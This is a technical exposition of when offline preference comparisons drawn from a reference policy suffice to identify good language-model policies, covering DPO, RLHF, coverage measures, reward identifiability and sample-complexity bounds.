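# When offline preference data from a reference policy suffice to identify good policies

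## Comparisons drawn from one fixed model

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in the training of language models that relies on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. A model that already follows instructions writes pairs of responses, people or another model compare them, and developers train on the results. When every comparison is in hand before training starts and nobody adds to them afterwards, they are offline preference data. The model that wrote the responses is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for short. ("Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions; for a language model the action is a whole response.)

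The goal is to find a policy that generates better responses than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but all the comparisons are between responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated. If excellent responses are rare in its output, the comparisons will include few of them. A fairly large body of theory addresses when a fixed set of comparisons is enough to find a near-optimal policy, and whether the answer depends on the training method.

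The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Lambert (2025) describes its steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fine-tune a base model on questions with good answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores. In May 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO) removed the need for a separate reward model. It became popular later that year, after the developers of models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 found that it needed a lower learning rate. Much of the research effort has since moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, but fixed preference pairs remain in use. For example, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage on 150,000 pairs, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

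### The judge and the hidden reward

Suppose that a prompt $x$ arrives, that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ independently writes two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and that a judge picks one. The usual assumption about the judge is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number that the learner never observes, and the judge prefers the first response with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

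When two responses have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to choose either. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. How often the judge chooses the worse response therefore determines the size of the gap. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a judge who never made a wrong choice would imply an unbounded reward.

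The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the judge's behaviour. Comparisons can therefore determine $r^*$ at best up to a function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone. The model also excludes cycles, in which a judge tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real judges may well have such preferences, but most of the theory does not cover them.

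Repeating the procedure $n$ times yields the dataset, a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. From it the learner must produce a policy $\hat\pi$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$, averaged over prompts and over the responses that $\pi$ writes. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ relative to a comparison policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi).$$

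The comparison policy is usually the best one available, but it need not be, and a good deal turns on the choice.

### The KL-regularised objective

Developers seldom maximise estimated reward alone. The estimate is reliable only near the responses that went into it, and a policy that chases high scores will drift away from them. The common remedy is a charge for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

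$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ puts little. The weight $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. In practice, the learner has to use an estimate $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$.

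This objective has an exact maximiser. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r^*(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}.$$

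The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. This policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential in the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. As $\beta$ grows, $\pi^*$ approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As $\beta$ shrinks, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the highest-reward response among those that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce. A response with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward.

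The literature therefore has two measures of success. Song and colleagues use $J_\beta$, which includes the penalty, while Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the plain reward $J$ and treat the penalty as a tool. A policy can be optimal by the first measure and still fall well short by the second.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The older route is two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In its first stage the developer fits a reward model $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. This means minimising

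$$-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The reward model $\hat r$ is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. In the second stage, the policy generates new responses to prompts and $\hat r$ scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy to increase the score minus the KL penalty.

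The second stage uses new responses but no new judgements. Song and colleagues call such methods "online" because the responses are new, while other authors reserve the word for methods that collect new comparisons during training. Under the second definition, two-stage RLHF on a frozen dataset is offline, since everything it learns about the judge comes from the original $n$ comparisons.

DPO is the shorter route. Its inventors, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved it for the reward. Taking logarithms gives

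$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

On its own this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can afford to compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

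The judge's choices now depend on the optimal policy directly. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, apply maximum likelihood as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is short for $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

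In this loss, $r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the $\hat r$ of the reward-model loss, so a policy trained with DPO defines an implicit reward model. Each gradient step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Training does not sample responses from the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution does not restrict which rewards the method can express, provided that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every response nonzero probability and $\pi_\theta$ can be any policy. Under these conditions, every reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a function of the prompt. Several authors therefore called the two routes equivalent. Song and colleagues object that equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every response,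 while fitting to data can guarantee only that it is right on average over responses like those in the data. This difference is harmless for common responses but may be serious for rare ones.

### Density-ratio coverage

To say how rare is too rare, the theory compares the policy of interest with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ response by response. The ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the factor by which $\pi$ favours a response more than the reference policy does. One way to summarise these ratios is to take the largest, and the other is to average them over the responses that $\pi$ itself writes:

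$$C^\pi_\infty = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Both equal 1 when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and larger values mean worse coverage. The average never exceeds the maximum and is often far below it, because an extreme ratio on a response that $\pi$ rarely gives adds little to the average.

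The average form appears when we bound how errors carry over from one policy to another. Suppose a fitted reward has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the kind of accuracy the comparisons can give. Averaging over $\pi$ reweights each response by the density ratio, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean absolute error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues use a version of this bound for reward differences. If $C^\pi = 100$, an error that is tolerable on the reference policy's responses may be ten times as large on those of $\pi$.

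Suppose now that the learner simply optimises $\hat r$. Its suboptimality against $\pi$ is at most the error in valuing $\pi$ plus the error in valuing $\hat\pi$, that is, a multiple of $(\sqrt{C^{\pi}} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}})\,\varepsilon$. The comparison policy $\pi$ is fixed, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ may cover it. Coverage of $\hat\pi$ is harder to ensure, because the learner chose $\hat\pi$ for its high estimated reward, and overestimates arise most easily where data are thin. Since $\hat\pi$ is not known in advance, this kind of guarantee needs a bound on coverage for every policy that the learner could output, a condition called global coverage. Single-policy coverage requires only that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cover the comparison policy. Methods that need only this condition usually rely on some form of pessimism, which scores each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data.

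Global coverage is very hard to achieve for a language model. If the learner could output any policy, including one that always gives a particular response, the largest density ratio is at least the number of possible responses, because some response must have a reference probability no greater than one over that number. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty tokens. Any useful result must therefore restrict the policies or measure coverage through features of the responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage through features, using a quantity that never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller.

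### Three responses, one of them rare

For example, suppose there is a single prompt with three possible responses, to which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the third is the best. The policy that always gives the first response has $C^\pi = 1/0.50 = 2$. The policy that always gives the third has $C^\pi = 1/0.01 = 100$, and its largest density ratio is also 100. Single-policy coverage is therefore excellent when the comparison policy always gives the first response, but global coverage is fifty times worse if the learner can output any of the three.

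If we draw responses in pairs, the third response is paired with one of the others with probability $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2%. In 1,000 comparisons, we should expect about 490 between the first and second responses, another 490 between identical responses, where the judge's choice carries no information, and about 20 that help show whether the third response is any good.

Suppose the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The third response should then win about 15 of its 20 comparisons, and the chance that it wins no more than half is around 2%, so the learner will probably rank it first. The estimated size of its advantage is much less certain, with a standard error of about 0.5, compared with 0.09 for the gap between the two common responses. If the dataset had 100 comparisons instead of 1,000, there would be about a one in seven chance that none of them included the third response.

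The KL weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the learner acts on the rewards it estimates. Under the true rewards, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives the third response less than 3% of the probability when $\beta = 1$ and 60% when $\beta = 0.2$. In the second case, the largest density ratio is 60 and the average is about 36. A small $\beta$ therefore allows a large gain, but also a large loss if the 20 comparisons are misleading by chance.

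### Pairs that another model wrote

Actual datasets often depart from this picture. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* uses 150,000 pairs from a public dataset that the Allen Institute for AI built for its own model. Each pair contains a response from Qwen3-32B, a fairly capable model, and one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduced the dataset, argues that the quality of preference data depends mainly on the gap between the two responses, so a developer can get a useful signal by pairing a decent answer with a deliberately worse one. Neither response comes from the model in training. A Bradley–Terry judge comparing two draws from the same source is at best a loose description of such data.

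Song and colleagues account for part of this by writing $\mu$ for the distribution that produced the responses and keeping $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy in the KL penalty. Kim and colleagues note that when a different model supplied the responses, that model's coverage replaces the reference policy's. In the example, a second model that produced the third response half the time would raise the share of informative pairs from 2% to 50%. For DPO with pairs of unknown origin, Rafailov and colleagues suggested first training a stand-in for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch with the model that produced the pairs. Most of the theorems still assume that $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same.

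### Why a learner may miss the best response

A learner given a fixed set of comparisons may fail to settle on the third response because no number of such comparisons could identify it. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ had given that response probability zero, it would appear in no pair, and only an assumption that ties its reward to those of other responses could help. The judge and the reference policy determine what unlimited comparisons would reveal.

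There may also be too few comparisons, even if more of them would eventually have sufficed. The question is then how many comparisons are needed for a given accuracy. If the reference policy produces the best response with probability one in a million, only one pair in 500,000 compares that response with another. Kim and colleagues cite worst-case proofs that rely on this kind of rarity. The proofs use two possible responses and a reference policy so lopsided that the better response is likely never to appear until the number of samples is roughly as large as the coverage of the target.

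A learner can also fail because its algorithm uses the data poorly, even when the data contain enough evidence to identify a good policy. Huang and colleagues draw this distinction for overoptimisation, the decline in true quality as training pushes an estimated reward higher. It could be "information-theoretic", in which case no method could avoid it on the same data, or "algorithmic", in which case a better method could. If a learner puts most of its probability on a response that appears twice in the data, when a well-covered alternative was nearly as good, the failure is algorithmic. More comparisons could fix it, but so could a better algorithm.

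## Which rewards and policies the comparisons can pin down

Suppose that comparisons cost nothing and the learner can have as many as it likes. For any two responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces for the same prompt, the learner then knows exactly how often the judge prefers the first to the second. Inverting the logistic function turns that win rate into a reward gap:

$$r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) = \log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}.$$

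The data determine only these gaps, however large $n$ becomes. The reward is still known only up to a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt.

### Why the missing constant does no harm

The constant would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the best answer to a medical question is better than the best answer to a request for a poem. It does not matter for choosing a policy, because every policy has to answer the same prompts. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

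$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r^*(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'}\, r^*(x,y')\Big].$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward raises both inner averages by $c(x)$, since each policy's probabilities sum to one, so their difference stays the same. The KL penalty does not involve the reward, so the constant does not change how the regularised objective $J_\beta$ ranks policies. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ does not change either, because the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels this factor.

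The same cancellation occurs with estimated rewards. Song and colleagues prove that if a policy maximises the KL-regularised objective for an estimate $\hat r$, it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the average error in the estimated reward gap between a response drawn from $\pi^*$ and one drawn from the learned policy. A reward model could therefore be too high by 1,000 on every response to some prompt and still lead to an optimal policy.

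A developer who needed the constants could ask judges to compare responses to different prompts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that their results extend easily to such data.

### Unrelated responses and the comparison graph

The reward gaps the learner can work out depend on how the rewards of different responses are related. The least helpful case is when they are unrelated. We can describe this case with one-hot features, where each response's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, so each reward is a separate unknown.

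For a single prompt, the comparisons form a graph in which each point is a response and each edge joins two responses that the judge compares. The comparisons identify the rewards, up to the usual constant, exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of responses. Each edge gives the reward gap between its two responses, and gaps add up along a path. If A is 1 better than B and B is 2 better than C, then A is 3 better than C, even if nobody compared A with C. In a connected graph, the learner can therefore work out every gap. If the graph falls into separate pieces, we can add any number to all the rewards in one piece without changing the win rate of any compared pair, so the comparisons don't determine the gaps between pieces.

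The graph Laplacian expresses this in linear algebra. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that are between responses $i$ and $j$. The Laplacian $L$ is the matrix with $-w_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and with the sum of response $i$'s shares in the $i$th place on the diagonal. For any vector $u$ with one entry per response,

$$u^\top L\, u = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2.$$

A vector $u$ is in the null space of $L$, meaning $Lu = 0$, exactly when this sum is zero. That requires $u_i = u_j$ across every edge, so $u$ must be constant on each connected piece. The null space therefore contains exactly the changes to the rewards that leave all win rates the same, and its dimension is the number of pieces. If the judge compares only A with B and C with D, the dimension is two, because the rewards of A and B can shift together independently of those of C and D. Comparing B with C as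 well would reduce the dimension to one, leaving only the harmless shift of all rewards by the same constant.

With two independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the share is $w_{ij} = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)$. An edge then joins every two responses that the reference policy can produce, and a response that it never produces is an isolated point. Some edges can be very weak. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, about 0.03 and about 0.99. The eigenvalue near 0.03 corresponds roughly to the comparison of the rare response with the other two, and it shrinks to zero as that response disappears from the data. While the weak edges remain, they still connect the rare response to the others, but estimating its relative reward takes more comparisons.

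The one-hot case is close to hopeless for language models. Long responses almost never repeat, so if a dataset has one pair per prompt, the graph for each prompt has a single edge and an astronomical number of isolated points. The learner gets some information about the reward gap between the two compared responses and none about any other gap. A model can learn about new responses from such data only through features that responses share.

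### Rewards that are linear in features

The standard assumption is that $r^*(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the response and $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights. Zhu and colleagues say that developers usually obtain $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pre-trained model. They hold $\phi$ fixed to simplify the analysis, although reward training for InstructGPT could adjust both $\phi$ and $\theta$.

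A comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$ now gives the value of $\theta\cdot(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2))$. The values of $\theta\cdot u$ and $\theta\cdot v$ determine $\theta\cdot(au+bv)$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$, so the comparisons determine the component of $\theta$ in the span of the feature differences in the data. The component perpendicular to that span has no effect on any win rate in the data. Because the span combines differences from all the prompts, comparisons on one prompt can determine reward differences on another.

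To summarise the differences we can average their outer products:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^\top\Big].$$

The null space of $\Sigma$ is the set of directions perpendicular to every observed difference. With one-hot features and one prompt, $\Sigma$ is the graph Laplacian. Zhu and colleagues use the version of $\Sigma$ computed from the $n$ actual pairs, and they bound the error of the fitted weights only as $\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)}$. This is a semi-norm, a measure of length that can be zero for a nonzero vector. An estimate can therefore have zero error by this measure and still be far from $\theta$ in a direction that the data never varied.

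A policy enters the calculation through its average features, $\phi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]$, because

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \theta\cdot(\phi_\pi - \phi_{\pi'}).$$

The comparisons determine this number when $\phi_\pi - \phi_{\pi'}$ lies in the span. The natural choice for $\pi'$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whose value serves as the zero point. When the difference lies partly outside the span, the comparisons determine only part of the gap. A bound on the size of $\theta$ may still settle which policy is better, if it keeps the unknown part smaller in magnitude than the known part.

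What does $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ contribute to the span? Fix a prompt, let $\mu_x$ be the mean feature vector of the reference policy's responses, and expand the product for two independent draws. The two squared terms each give $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$, and by independence the two cross terms each give $\mu_x\mu_x^\top$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top \mid x\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top\mid x] - 2\,\mu_x\mu_x^\top = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\phi(x,y)\mid x\big).$$

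Averaging over prompts gives $\Sigma$, which measures only the variation among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model always answers legal questions formally and always tells jokes casually. Its tone varies a lot across prompts, but its comparisons contain no information about whether judges like formality, because both responses in every pair have the same tone.

### A response that nobody compared

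Song and colleagues give a small case in which the features do a great deal of work. There is one prompt and there are three responses, with features

$$\phi(y_1) = (1,0),\qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad \phi(y_3) = (0,1).$$

The data contain only comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$, whose feature difference is $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The feature difference between $y_1$ and $y_3$ is $(1,-1)$, twice that vector, so the reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_3$ must be twice the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

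Suppose that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The third response then has a reward 2 higher than the first and should beat it 88% of the time, although no judge has seen the third response. The comparisons don't determine the individual weights, because adding the same number to both weights adds a constant to every reward. Zhu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the weights to sum to zero, which here gives $\theta = (-1,1)$ and rewards of $-1$, 0 and 1.

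The learner can estimate how $y_3$ compares with $y_1$ even though the data never include $y_3$. A policy that always gives $y_3$ has an infinite density ratio relative to the data, but its feature coverage is finite because the data span the direction that the learner needs. We can measure feature coverage by $v^\top\Sigma^{+}v$, where $v$ is the feature difference in question and $\Sigma^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma$ on the span. If the data contain equal numbers of $y_1$ and $y_2$, drawn independently, this quantity is 2 for the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 8 for the gap between $y_1$ and $y_3$. It is four times larger for $y_3$ because any error in the measured gap doubles when the learner extends it to $y_3$, so the squared error quadruples.

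In this example $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives all three responses equal probability, even though the data contain only two. With $\beta = 1$ and the rewards above, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data have become less likely, including the one the judge preferred. Song and colleagues use the example to explain why the probabilities of winners and losers can both fall during DPO training while the model improves, a pattern that had puzzled people who use DPO. (The weights they print, $(10,1)$, make the first response the best, but their conclusion needs the opposite order.) The KL-regularised optimum can use what the learner infers about $y_3$ only because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives that response some probability.

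With one-hot features, we cannot make this inference from the same data, because the third response is an isolated point in the graph and its reward could be any number.

Song and colleagues also simulated both situations. In one, they generated 100 responses with 16 features each and drew 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50, leaving out the best response. Both DPO and two-stage RLHF lowered the average probability of preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best response. In the other, they used 500 responses with no shared features, and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, where rewards could be arbitrarily bad. The DPO loss cannot prevent this, since it depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of compared responses. Multiplying all of those probabilities by 0.9 leaves the loss unchanged and shifts the lost probability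 to responses that no one has judged. The total probability of the compared responses depends on the form of the policy and the optimiser.

In the example, Song and colleagues show that the data cover every policy by averaging $\phi\phi^\top$ over single responses, which is the usual test when a learner observes rewards directly. Comparisons require a test based on the matrix of feature differences, and the two tests can give different results. If the third response's features are changed to $(1,1)$, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the first two responses is still invertible, so the data pass the usual test for every policy. But adding $c$ to both weights now raises the first two rewards by $c$ and the third by $2c$. This keeps the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same but lets the gap to $y_3$ take any value.

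With one-hot features, connecting $m$ responses takes at least $m-1$ different comparisons, which is infeasible for all the responses a language model could write. With linear features, $d$ linearly independent feature differences determine every reward gap, for every prompt and any number of responses, so a few comparisons can suffice when $d$ is small.

These conclusions all assume that the features are right. Suppose the two coordinates in the example are the shares of a response devoted to the bare answer and to explanation. The judge prefers a half-and-half response to a bare answer, so the linear model implies that pure explanation would be better still, but the judge might hate it. Repeating the comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$ could never reveal the mistake, because a linear reward can fit any single gap perfectly. Guarantees for a learner whose features are wrong are a separate problem.

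### Judges with different tastes

So far we have assumed a single judge, or a group that behaves like one. Suppose instead that two kinds of user are equally common and that their reward gaps on some pair of responses are 2 and $-2$. One kind picks the first response 88% of the time and the other 12%, so the pooled win rate is 50%. A learner that ignores who made each choice will estimate that the two responses are equally good, and more data will make that estimate more precise. If the dataset identifies the users, the same choices show two strong, opposite preferences.

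Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses data with this kind of record. User $i$ has the reward $\lambda_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where all users share the features $\phi$ but each has their own weights $\lambda_i$. The learner has to estimate both the features and the weights, and variation among users can help. Suppose the true features are accuracy and warmth, and one user cares only about accuracy. A learner could misjudge the warmth of every response and still predict this user's choices perfectly. The choices of a second user who values warmth would contradict the learner's estimates of warmth.

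Kang proves that it is enough for the users' weights to span every feature direction, or equivalently for the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top$ over users to be invertible. Any error in the shared features then shows up in at least one user's choices. But differences among users cannot make up for missing variation in the responses. If the responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are all equally warm, nobody's choices between them will depend on warmth.

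Kang's theorem for logged data concerns a learner that fits rewards by maximum likelihood and then gives each user the response with the highest estimated reward. It assumes that

- the dataset records which of a finite set of users made each choice, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ independently wrote the responses;
- the learner searches a compact class of rewards (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own limits), and the truth belongs to it;
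- under every reward in the class, each user's best response to a prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

"Best" here means best among responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce. Under these assumptions, the number of comparisons needed to reach an expected suboptimality of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The margin is what makes so fast a rate possible. If an estimated reward is wrong by less than half the margin everywhere, it still picks the right response for every user. Together with compactness, this leaves only finitely many different rules for choosing responses. A rule is either optimal or worse by at least some fixed amount, so the learner never has to separate two rules that are almost equally good. Every suboptimal rule also predicts the judges' choices worse than the truth does, by at least some amount $\kappa$ in average log-loss. The chance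 that $n$ random comparisons hide a difference of that size falls exponentially:

$$P(\text{suboptimality} > 0) \le 2N e^{-cn}, \qquad c = \frac{\kappa^2}{128\,(\log 2 + 2B)^2},$$

where $B$ bounds the rewards and $N$ is the number of rewards needed to approximate the whole class to within $\kappa/32$. Each tenfold improvement in $\varepsilon$ therefore costs the same number of extra comparisons. That number may be enormous. With $B = 5$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the guarantee asks for about 340 million. In Kang's simulations, which involve no language model, average suboptimality fell roughly exponentially over 100,000 logged comparisons, so the constants may be very loose.

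The margin assumption is restrictive because it applies to every reward in the class, not just the true one. The ordinary linear class contains all weight vectors up to a certain length. If one of them makes response A best and another makes B best, a continuous path between them passes through a tie for best, where the margin is zero. The theorem therefore excludes this class, apart from trivial cases. It also excludes prompts whose best answer has an equally good paraphrase, unless we treat the two as one response. Kang defends the margin by arguing that annotators often disagree about close comparisons.

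The paper's main claim, that user diversity is both necessary and sufficient for the fast rate, also has a problem, because its results imply that diversity holds whenever the other assumptions do. The case in which diversity fails therefore never arises. The logged-data theorem does not assume diversity, as Kang's appendix points out. Its proof shows that any reward that leads to a suboptimal choice must also predict the recorded choices measurably worse. Elsewhere Kang proves that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition, which counts only errors that would change some user's best response, so the theorem's assumptions already imply diversity. Intuitively, an error in the features that affects no user's choices also affects no user's reward, so it cannot lead to a bad response for any of them.

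Diversity would matter more for a user who is not in the data. If a new user's weights are a combination of existing users' weights, the new user's reward is the same combination of rewards the learner already knows, and a few comparisons from the new user could be enough to find the proportions. If the new user cares about something no earlier user cared about, the earlier users' choices do not determine that part of the reward.

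## How many comparisons a linear reward needs

With unlimited comparisons and a linear reward, a learner can value any policy whose features lie in the span of the data. With only $n$ comparisons, the judge's random choices add noise, which causes the largest errors in feature directions along which few pairs differ. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a pessimistic learner can still use fixed data to compete with any policy whose average features the data cover well. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the feature dimension $d$ and to the square of a coverage measure.

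### The error in the fitted weights

Let $L$ be the greatest length of any feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, and $B$ the greatest length of any weight vector that the learner considers. Every reward then lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, and two rewards differ by at most $2LB$. The learner picks $\hat\theta$ from these weight vectors by maximum likelihood. Write $\|z\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{z^\top\Sigma z}$, with $\Sigma$ computed from the $n$ recorded pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

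$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma \;\le\; C\,\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, the full statement adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to it, and a term $\lambda B^2$ under the root.) The square of the left-hand side is the average, over the recorded pairs, of the squared error in the estimated reward gap.

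The proof compares the noise in the data with the curvature of the loss. The judge's choices are random, so the gradient of the loss at the true weights is not quite zero. Each of the $d$ directions contributes about $1/n$ to the gradient's squared size, so its size is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, relative to $\Sigma$, in every direction in which the data vary. The weights that minimize the loss are therefore within about $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ of the true weights.

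The constant $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap, where the curve is flattest. The formula gives $\gamma\approx 0.197$ for $LB=1$ and $0.045$ for $LB=3$, so dividing by $\gamma$ multiplies the error by about 5 and 22, respectively. The proof in the appendix uses a safer version with $2LB$ in the exponents, because a reward gap can be that large. With this version, $\gamma$ is about 0.105 and 0.0025, and the error is multiplied by about 10 and 405.

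Large gaps are hard to measure because the judge's choices become almost certain. The better response wins 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes a great many comparisons. But the bound applies this worst case to every pair, including close ones, where each choice carries much more information. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) traces the exponential dependence on reward size in several guarantees to this step, and describes methods that reduce it by weighting each observation by the slope at its own gap. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) keeps the uniform bound and fits two reward functions in this way, with the same limit on the length of the weights. For a learner that collects new comparisons, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations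 of Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound with a similar factor, $e^{2R+R/\beta}$, where $R$ limits the size of the rewards. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 160,000.

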